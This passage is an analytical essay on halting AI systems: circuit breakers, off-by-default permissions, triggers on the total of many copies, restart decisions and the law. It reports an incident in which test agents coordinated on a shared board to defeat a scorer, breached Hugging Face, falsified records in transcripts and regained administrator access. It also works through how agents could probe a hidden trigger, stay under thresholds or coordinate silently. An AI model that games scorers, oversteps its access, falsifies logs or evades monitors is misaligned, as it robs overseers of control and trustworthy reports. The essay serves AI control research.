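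Using both kinds of halt is better than using one. If a model ignores 11.7% of instructions and the outside halt fails 1% of the time, both fail together in about 0.1% of cases. But this assumes the failures are unrelated. A system determined to continue would ignore the instruction and also look for a weakness in the outside halt, so the true figure could be much closer to 1%, or well above it.

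The outside halt must therefore be beyond the system's reach. An agent that administers the servers that run its own controls may be able to change those controls, and confinement can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Attackers can also target safety equipment itself, as they did with Triton, the malware found in the Saudi plant in 2017.

Gruetzemacher argues that people can contain a superintelligent system without outsmarting it, by building halts on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence removes. He suggests, for example, rapid shutdown controls for energy infrastructure that only a person can physically operate, and hardware that will not run an autonomous machine without cryptographic authorisation. A processor cannot run without electricity, however intelligent its program is. Manheim's provable limits have the same advantage over heuristic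 thresholds.

The system could still get around these controls through the people who operate them. Conitzer notes that a system in even a very strong sandbox could use its channel to humans to persuade one of them to change the setup. Requiring two people to approve any change would help, although the system could persuade both.

### Making off the default

Many halts work only if a stop signal reaches the machine, so anything that blocks the signal defeats the halt. Engineers can avoid this by making the machine need a signal to keep running. A reactor's magnetically held control rods work this way.

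For an AI agent, the equivalent is a permission that expires. Suppose the agent's passwords stop working unless a separate monitor renews them every 10 seconds. An agent that cut its connection to the monitor would only halt itself. To keep running, it would have to forge the renewals or convince the monitor that nothing was wrong. Digitally signing the renewals makes them extremely difficult to forge, as long as the signing key stays on a machine the agent cannot reach.

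The drawback is that ordinary network faults can cause false halts. If one renewal in 1,000 goes missing at random, halting the agent after a single miss would cause about nine false halts a day. Waiting for two misses in a row would reduce this to about one every 116 days, and waiting for three would reduce it to fewer than one every 300 years. Real faults often last longer than 10 seconds, so the actual figures would be worse. Waiting for three misses can also add as much as 30 seconds to the response time, which is a long time for a fast system.

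Loss of signal should not always mean an immediate full stop. A chemical plant under AI control would need to shut down in sequence, and a hospital system might have to hand over to staff. The EU's AI Act, as Perez notes, requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but gives little guidance on what that state is or what to do if the system resists.

Making systems default to off also gives attackers a new opportunity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open problems how to keep a misaligned AI from using an off-switch against other AI systems. If those systems stop whenever a signal disappears, an attacker can stop them by blocking the signal. A misaligned system might use this to disable the AI tools its operators use to monitor it. Operators can protect themselves by having the system lose its permissions whenever those tools go down.

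## Count the copies and the places where they run

A halt that works on one AI system may do little against a thousand copies of it. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as they have computers for, each on a different task. In the earlier threshold example, one system could add 40 units of harmful work an hour without reaching its trigger, so it needed 250 hours to do the 10,000 units that serious harm required. A thousand copies, each with its own trigger and the same margin, could together do 40,000 units an hour and reach 10,000 in 15 minutes without setting off any trigger.

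The breaker therefore has to measure the total. The ordinary work of the thousand copies averages 60,000 units an hour. If the copies' busy hours are independent, the variations largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only about 316 units (10 × √1,000). The operator can set a trigger on the total at about 61,265 units, four standard deviations above the average, and expect only one false halt in 3.6 years. The whole group can then do about 1,265 units of extra work an hour without triggering a halt, so serious harm takes about eight hours.

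| Number of copies | Time to serious harm, one trigger per copy | Time to serious harm, one trigger on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 hours | 250 hours |
| 10 | 25 hours | 79 hours |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |

When the copies have separate triggers, doubling their number halves the time they need, but when one trigger applies to their total, halving the time requires four times as many copies.

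Real copies are not independent, because their users start and finish work at the same hours. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the hourly totals of any two copies raises the standard deviation of the group's total to about 3,180 units. The operator then has to set the trigger much higher to avoid false halts, which shrinks the eight hours to 47 minutes. Adjusting the trigger for the time of day would recover some of that time. A false halt also disrupts more work, since it stops a thousand copies instead of one.

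### Deciding which agents to add up

To measure a total, the operator has to know which agents belong together, and every simple rule leaves some out. Counting the agents in one customer's account misses a group spread over several accounts, and counting all copies of one model misses cooperation between different models. The operator also can't count copies running on computers it doesn't know about.

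*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests looking at how agents interact instead. A monitor would watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data, and for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone. This could reveal a group nobody planned. The paper also recommends tracking how fast a group's abilities grow, because there may be no clear moment when it becomes dangerous. All of these methods require the monitor to have access to the exchanges between agents.

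### Coordination with and without messages

The same paper gives several reasons why AI agents could coordinate more easily than people. They can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every agent without layers of managers. Copies of one model are also less likely to have conflicting goals.

Blocking messages between copies of a model might not stop them from coordinating. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the information desk, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of a model have much more in common than two friends, so each could predict fairly well what the others would do in the same situation. If they all reasoned that it was best to behave well until some public event, they could change their behaviour together without communicating.

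Silent coordination seems most plausible for simple choices, such as whether to report another copy's misbehaviour. Copies with different tasks have different information and may reach different conclusions, and complicated work is hard to divide up without discussion.

More copies also give people more chances to catch one. Suppose reviewers have a 0.1% chance each hour of catching any given copy at harmful work. One copy working for 250 hours has a 22% chance of being caught. A thousand copies working for 15 minutes have the same 22% chance, because the total is 250 copy-hours either way. But if reviewers catch a copy halfway through, the operator has 125 hours left to respond in the first case and seven and a half minutes in the second.

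Catching one copy misbehaving could expose all the others, because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. One copy's behaviour in a given situation is therefore good evidence of what the others would do. The operator benefits from this only if it is willing to halt every copy on evidence from one, which is disruptive if alarms are often false. If each copy causes one false alarm a year, a thousand copies cause almost three a day. Waiting for three alarms in the same hour would cut the false halts to about two a year, but it would also leave the copies running after the first two real alarms.

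### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on coordination between copies comes from the OpenAI tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it could redact non-public information.

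The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training could not get a file it needed and left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed activity on the board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using the board. The on-call staff advised that there was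 no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' combined traffic overloaded and crashed the shared service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. Reinstalling the service erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

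A new board appeared the next day. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents spent most of their effort looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept fake solutions.

Some agents looked for clues about the scorer in data held by Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them obtained working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board. Agents got into the company's systems the next day. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board then joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They ran their own code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

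At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs unexpectedly. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this halt was probably luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found that its agents had collected credentials matching ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

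Even after the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of that day's agents ran on a different model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier copies had left for others to find, because stopping those copies had not removed it.

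### What the agents' coordination reveals

Nobody had set a trigger on the group's total activity, but the total did lead to a halt when it crashed the shared service on 4 July. Individual agents were much less conspicuous. Seventy thousand messages and files among 1,200 agents is about 58 each, spread over as much as five days. (For agents that were never supposed to communicate, the right threshold was zero.)

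The agents also divided up the work. One with an unusually large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. To get information for the others, several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Monitoring based on the assumption that every agent pursues its own score would have led to wrong conclusions about this behavior.

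Some evidence suggests that copies think alike. Two agents started separate message boards on 8 July, apparently without the second knowing about the first. Agents also invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart. Their shared predicament seems to have mattered too, since OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. But the research model behind about 95% of these agents had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had already rewarded such improvised communication.

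The incident is evidence against relying on one copy to expose the others. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so. People had caught a few agents using a board in May and again in June, but did not halt the rest in response.

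Measuring a group's activity also requires accurate records of it. The investigators found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since the falsified records were in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The agents were mostly frank in their written reasoning about what they were doing, so a monitor that read it would have had a good chance of noticing the falsification.

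### How far the incident is from superintelligence

The agents attacked another company because they misunderstood how their answers were scored. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by simply submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days working together to defeat the check they expected. A superintelligent system would presumably have discovered sooner that there was no check.

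The agents also showed little sign of resisting people. They often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak examples of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. After Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent waited for it to be restored and another posted the news on the board. This puts the incident somewhere between accidental and adversarial loss of control, because the agents knowingly worked around restrictions, but nobody was trying to stop them for most of that time.

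The evidence has weaknesses too. There was so much text that Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say that it made mistakes and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. They also looked almost entirely at one week. OpenAI says that, in experiments it calls preliminary, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced this kind of behaviour to less than 1% of the level seen in the tests.

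One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. That seems fair, because the agents organised themselves across hundreds of separate environments even though they had misread their own test. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to connect it with the agents. A more capable group would probably waste less effort and leave fewer frank explanations of its plans.

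### Breakers, caps and expiry times for groups

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes staged breakers that start by slowing agents and end with a general pause. They suit this problem because they respond to activity across a whole network. But a breaker that counts only transactions on official channels would have missed the agents' communication in July, which went through a service built for something else. To catch such communication, a breaker would also have to measure traffic on every service that the agents share.

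The paper's argument assumes that any single safeguard will fail and depends on several layers failing for unrelated reasons. At OpenAI, one shared service contributed to several of the failures, so they were related. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards need to be independent of one another.

A population cap limits how many copies may run at once. In the example with one trigger per copy, a cap of ten guarantees 25 hours. Software that the agents cannot change has to enforce the cap, and the operator gets less useful work done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, so a cap low enough to matter would have forced the company to test its models far more slowly.

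Expiry times on agents' permissions work well against copies that people have forgotten about, but less well against agents that can leave notes for others. The agent that started the July board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, it passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the group's chief organiser. Expiry times therefore need to be combined with regular clearing of any storage that agents share.

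Halting an agent should also halt any sub-agents it has started. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to a small number of sub-agents, and these could keep running after their parent stopped. The operator can prevent this by tying each sub-agent's permissions to its parent's, so that cancelling the parent's permissions also cancels those of every sub-agent below it. This would have done little in July, because most of the agents had no common parent and first came into contact on the board.

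Commercial tools of this kind already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The vendor says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product covers only the credentials it controls.

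OpenAI has also changed its own procedure so that its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time to respond. The procedure would still be too slow for the thousand copies in the example, which could finish four times over in the hour it allows. The company is working on tools that stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

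Who can apply such controls depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose caps and expiry times on its own. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on rules, and none of them can act on the whole system alone. The open internet has no central authority, so some controls there depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

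The July tests began in the first and easiest setting, with every agent under OpenAI's control. Within days the agents were active in other companies' systems. Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it had to ask a cloud company to cut off an environment the agents were using there.

### One building or everywhere

An AI system that runs in one building and has no copies elsewhere is fairly easy to halt. Someone with authority over the building can stop it by cutting the power, and they need to know only where the system is.

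A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run it. Even a company halting its own model can miss a copy. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, they found another version and shut it down too. It carried little traffic and was apparently not hiding.

If a system runs at 20 sites and each site's halt works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 work is 36%. If each works 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. One site left running may be enough to start new copies elsewhere, so the operators would also need to halt all the sites at about the same time and keep the system's files from spreading again.

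The largest models need many specialised chips, and a copy without them cannot run at a useful speed, so people have fewer places to search. This hardware requirement helps less if the system can also do harm with smaller models or rent computing power under false names.

A more ambitious idea is to build the halt into the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. A government or other authority could then stop a system by letting the licences lapse, without first finding every copy. This applies the off-by-default principle to the world's entire supply of chips.

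CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. The countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all of them. Chips sold without it would keep working, so the scheme would take years to become effective. The scheme would also be a very attractive target, because whoever controlled the licences could switch off other people's AI systems.

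If people can't identify the computers involved, they can only use blunt measures. The last steps in Gruetzemacher's plan are to cut networks and then power. Doing this in one building would be an inconvenience, but doing it across a country would also stop hospitals, water pumps and payments. A government would have to be very sure of the danger before ordering this, and an adversarial system would have a strong incentive to keep the government unsure.

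### Who may order a halt

As of early October 2026, few laws specify who may order an AI system to stop. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14(4)(e) will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure once the Act's duties for such systems take effect. It does not settle who may stop the system, what evidence they need, or who is responsible if nobody stops it. It also treats the system as one thing with one button, which fits a medical device much better than a thousand agents running on several companies' computers.

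The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, but it is still a bill. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody died, would fall under it only if the attack caused at least $100 million in damage or met another of the bill's triggers. A threshold based on completed harm is met only after the harm has happened, which is late for stopping a fast group of agents.

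Perez finds that Congress has enacted no federal system for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but grant no power to halt it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it. In a June 2026 executive order, the president recognised the risks from advanced AI agents but did not specify who may halt them.

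The US government has intervened in other ways. In June 2026, it used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic restrict two models. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under a voluntary agreement. Both measures worked, but they depended on a company that the government could find and that was willing to comply. The attack on Hugging Face ended without a government order.

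Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every site where an agentic system can be halted. He would also give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need to justify a halt. The power over infrastructure is the most useful against many copies, since a cloud company can cut off agents whose developer is slow to act or doesn't know they are there. A national authority would need a way to tell the company which agents to cut off, and it could not use the power on computers abroad without another government's help.

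## Decide what the pause is for and when to restart

After an operator stops every copy of a system it can find, someone has to decide whether and when the system may run again. A stock exchange can resume trading after a set time because its market usually improves somewhat during the halt, but a halted AI system improves only if people change something.

### Why a market can reopen after 15 minutes

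When prices fall 7% within minutes, sellers can outnumber buyers partly because people who would buy at the lower price haven't seen it yet or need time to raise the cash. During the halt they can read the news, call their clients and enter orders. The exchange then matches their orders with the sellers' in an auction, and trading resumes at the auction price.

So when the market reopens, it has more information and possibly more buyers than when it closed. The buyers come from outside and have their own reasons to return.

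### The same system comes back

Suppose a breaker stops an AI agent that has been copying confidential files, then restarts it 15 minutes later. The agent's behaviour depends largely on the model's weights, which don't change while the agent is off, so any reason it had to copy the files before the pause is still there afterwards.

The agent may also have learned where the trigger lies. Suppose the trigger is a fixed number between 80 and 100 units an hour, and the agent doesn't know which. It works at 90 for an hour. If it trips the breaker, the trigger is 90 or lower; otherwise it is higher. Five such trials, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow the range to less than one unit. About half of them would cause a halt, so with 15-minute halts the agent would be stopped for about 40 minutes in total. An agent that lost its memory at each restart could not do this search on its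 own, but the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face left notes that later copies used.

A halt removes the system's speed advantage, because the system does no thinking while it is off. People can use that time to investigate and make changes.

### Neutralise the threat before lifting containment

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into two steps. Containment stops the incident, and threat neutralisation removes its cause. He would not relax containment until neutralisation was complete.

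After an accident, neutralisation may require only shutting down the channel the agents used to coordinate. An adversarial system is much harder to neutralise. It may still be running in confinement, where it can try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. It may also have stored dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices, ready to start when the restrictions end. Those copies could learn from the failed first attempt.

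One proposed remedy is an AI system built to hunt down the hostile one. Gruetzemacher notes that it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which would create a second dangerous system. The only sure method he offers is to leave some containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

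If nobody can confirm that the threat is gone, a strict reading of his rule means that the system, and perhaps the network it ran on, never restarts. In practice, people will restart with some doubt, so they need to decide beforehand how much doubt is acceptable and who may accept it.

His "safe mode" is a useful intermediate step. After a breaker trips, systems would restart with restrictions so that people could diagnose them, and would return to full operation only after people had verified that the threat was gone. The diagnosis is less reliable than the restrictions, because a strategic system could behave well in safe mode just to get out of it. But without passwords or a network connection, it can do much less harm while people examine it, whatever its intentions.

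Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuited to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down electricity across a country. A false alarm would itself be catastrophic, disrupting medicine, food and water for possibly billions of people. He wants very strong verification and a decision at the highest political level, though he concedes that the verification may be slow. As a rough guide, the incident should be about as damaging as the shutdown before anyone orders one.

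False alarms would have to be rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the shutdown that prevents it. The shutdown is then worth ordering only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 years, an automatic breaker fails this test if it trips falsely more than about once in ten years. In the earlier threshold example, a trigger of 100 units an hour tripped falsely every 3.6 years, which is excellent for one agent but far too often for a national power grid.

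### What people can do in an hour, a week and three months

The value of a pause depends on how much useful work people can do during it, and on whether that work relies on evidence the system could have shaped, such as logs it could edit or its behaviour in tests.

| Length of pause | Work that does not rely on the system's evidence | Work that may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Cancel passwords, disconnect networks, halt other known copies, preserve the logs | Decide whether the alarm was false, work out what the system reached |
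| One week | Rebuild affected machines from clean copies, repair known security flaws, move essential services to an older model | Read the logs and the system's written reasoning, test its behaviour |
| Three months | Replace hardware, build isolated computing sites, bring in outside reviewers, settle who may approve a restart | Retrain the system and judge whether its goals have changed |

Recent experience suggests that even these pauses are too short. Investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it ended, and they had found falsified records in some transcripts. Operators can reduce the risk of falsification by keeping logs on machines the system cannot write to.

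Tests are harder to protect. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a halted system is hostile, and a harmless system always passes their tests. If a hostile system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. But if it can recognise the tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Three months of such testing would provide very little reassurance.

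The work in the middle column should therefore come first. It limits what the system can do after a restart, even if people have misjudged its goals. Running an older, weaker model instead is often the best choice, since customers get some service back without anyone having to trust the system that caused the halt.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two cases from 2026 show how companies have restarted after a pause. The US government's June order led Anthropic to withdraw a service from customers, while OpenAI's pauses later in the year mostly stopped training. Neither case involved a superintelligent system in the middle of a harmful act.

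On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order to bar foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

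Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, but not immediately. Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and his published log shows that he lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic may have spent most of that time deciding what to do, and other users may have lost access earlier. Still, the delay occurred even though the company was willing to switch off its own product.

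A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws in the company's tests, so Anthropic considered the danger minor. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether this was a false halt.

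The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

The order is unpublished, so outsiders can only infer the restart conditions from what Anthropic did. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and said this stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power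 for joint research.

Perez sees this as a template for future law because the restart happened in stages and depended on evidence. That seems right for the problem the government had identified, people misusing the model. The classifier addressed one known technique, and officials could test it without trusting the model's goals. A system with harmful goals would look for other techniques, and officials would learn little about those from blocking 99% of attempts at one.

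### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused work several times after the Hugging Face attack, and each pause covered something different. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and its October statement. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved in the attack.

| What OpenAI paused | When | How work resumed |
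|---|---|---|
| Leading models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | After OpenAI had strengthened and attacked its own research environments and widened monitoring |
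| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | On 28 August, under new safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | From 20 September | On 1 October, without live internet access |

These pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. When OpenAI moved halted work to more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

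Pausing training lets people change what the system will become, which withdrawing a product doesn't. OpenAI said it improved the methods that reward or discourage behaviour in training, and used more of the training to teach models to be honest about their actions. It also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

Some of the evidence OpenAI published before Astra's release came from Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July attack, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Sol's failures show that the tests can catch a model that doesn't hide its behaviour. But a model that recognised the tests could pass by behaving well during them, so Astra's perfect score is better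 evidence against careless rule-breaking than against deliberate deception.

Outsiders had even less information. After OpenAI announced the August pause, online commenters objected that nobody outside the company could check whether it had met its own conditions. Some suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a disappointing training run.

The September pause began after a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate with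 one another when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training after 11 days.

This was a better use of a pause than waiting a fixed time. Barring live internet access also limits a system regardless of its goals. But the search relied on AI agents to report the flaws they found, and a strategic agent might not report one it could use. OpenAI also concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a much more capable system might still be able to use a more difficult route.

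Independent checking was also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

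In November, OpenAI described a new central control that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. It also said it now requires a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough) during training as well as before release.

Work on stronger models continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cited employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who said some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones. The pauses had improved security around the models, but the companies had not worked out how to control the next ones.

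Anthropic then announced a pause that no incident had prompted. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued. The plan gives people specific work and makes the restart depend on results, though Anthropic will judge those results itself.

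### What halts cost

A halt also harms people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those users lost access to it for about two and a half weeks. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even after the restart, the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A pause does more harm as people come to depend on AI. Executives at security companies told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt a firm's work overnight, and that smaller firms are at greater risk because they are more likely to rely on the same few models. They recommend that firms list where they use AI, prepare a fallback for essential work and avoid depending on one provider. Many firms can't halt AI precisely themselves either. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisation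 had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

For developers, pausing means delay and extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic still insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

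These drawbacks make people want to weaken the breaker. American exchanges raised their thresholds after the halt of 1997, and China abandoned its breaker after four days. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its monitors might stop legitimate work, especially long tasks, and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions. Such adjustments are reasonable when false halts are accidental, but a strategic system could deliberately trip the breaker with harmless bursts of activity until tired staff raised the threshold or switched the breaker off.

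Operators can resist this pressure by making false halts less disruptive instead of rarer. In the earlier example, a strict trigger of 80 units an hour caused a false halt about every 44 hours. If each one stops all work for a three-hour review, the operator loses about 6% of its working time. If an older model or a restricted safe mode takes over within ten minutes, work stops completely for only about 0.4% of the time, and reviewers can still take three hours before restoring the system's full permissions.

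## Weigh the two positions: useless without alignment, or worth the time bought

Making a breaker cheaper to run is worth the effort only if the breaker would work on the systems people fear most. Some researchers think a pause mechanism is useless against a superintelligent system unless that system is already aligned. Others think it could buy valuable time, even if the system eventually got past it.

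### Why a careful system might never trip a breaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the first view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building a superintelligent system with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone from building one, which is a very different kind of pause from a circuit breaker.

Applied to breakers, their argument starts with designers choosing a trigger by imagining what a dangerous system would do. A system that plans much better than the designers can work out what they imagined and cause harm in a way they missed. It will then trip the breaker only by mistake, or because a halt suits it. We can expect this without knowing what the designers missed, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing without knowing which move will beat him.

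*AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, likens the problem to computer security, where defenders have to close every gap because intelligent opponents are looking for flaws and need to find only one.

Bostrom also doubted that a superintelligence could be confined. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* quotes Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out" and traces this pessimism to what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies. People could not have thought of some of these strategies, so a trigger set in advance might measure the wrong thing. People could not recognise other strategies as harmful even while watching them, so a reviewer would let them pass.

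Even reviewers who can recognise harm may be too few or too slow. If they check one action in 1,000 and a system needs only five harmful actions, they have a 99.5% chance of checking none of the five. If it needs 1,000 harmful actions, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one, but a fast system could finish all 1,000 before anyone responded.

The system might also leave the mechanism alone and persuade the people who control it not to use it. Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that kill switches will work in the long run because a superintelligent system could do this.

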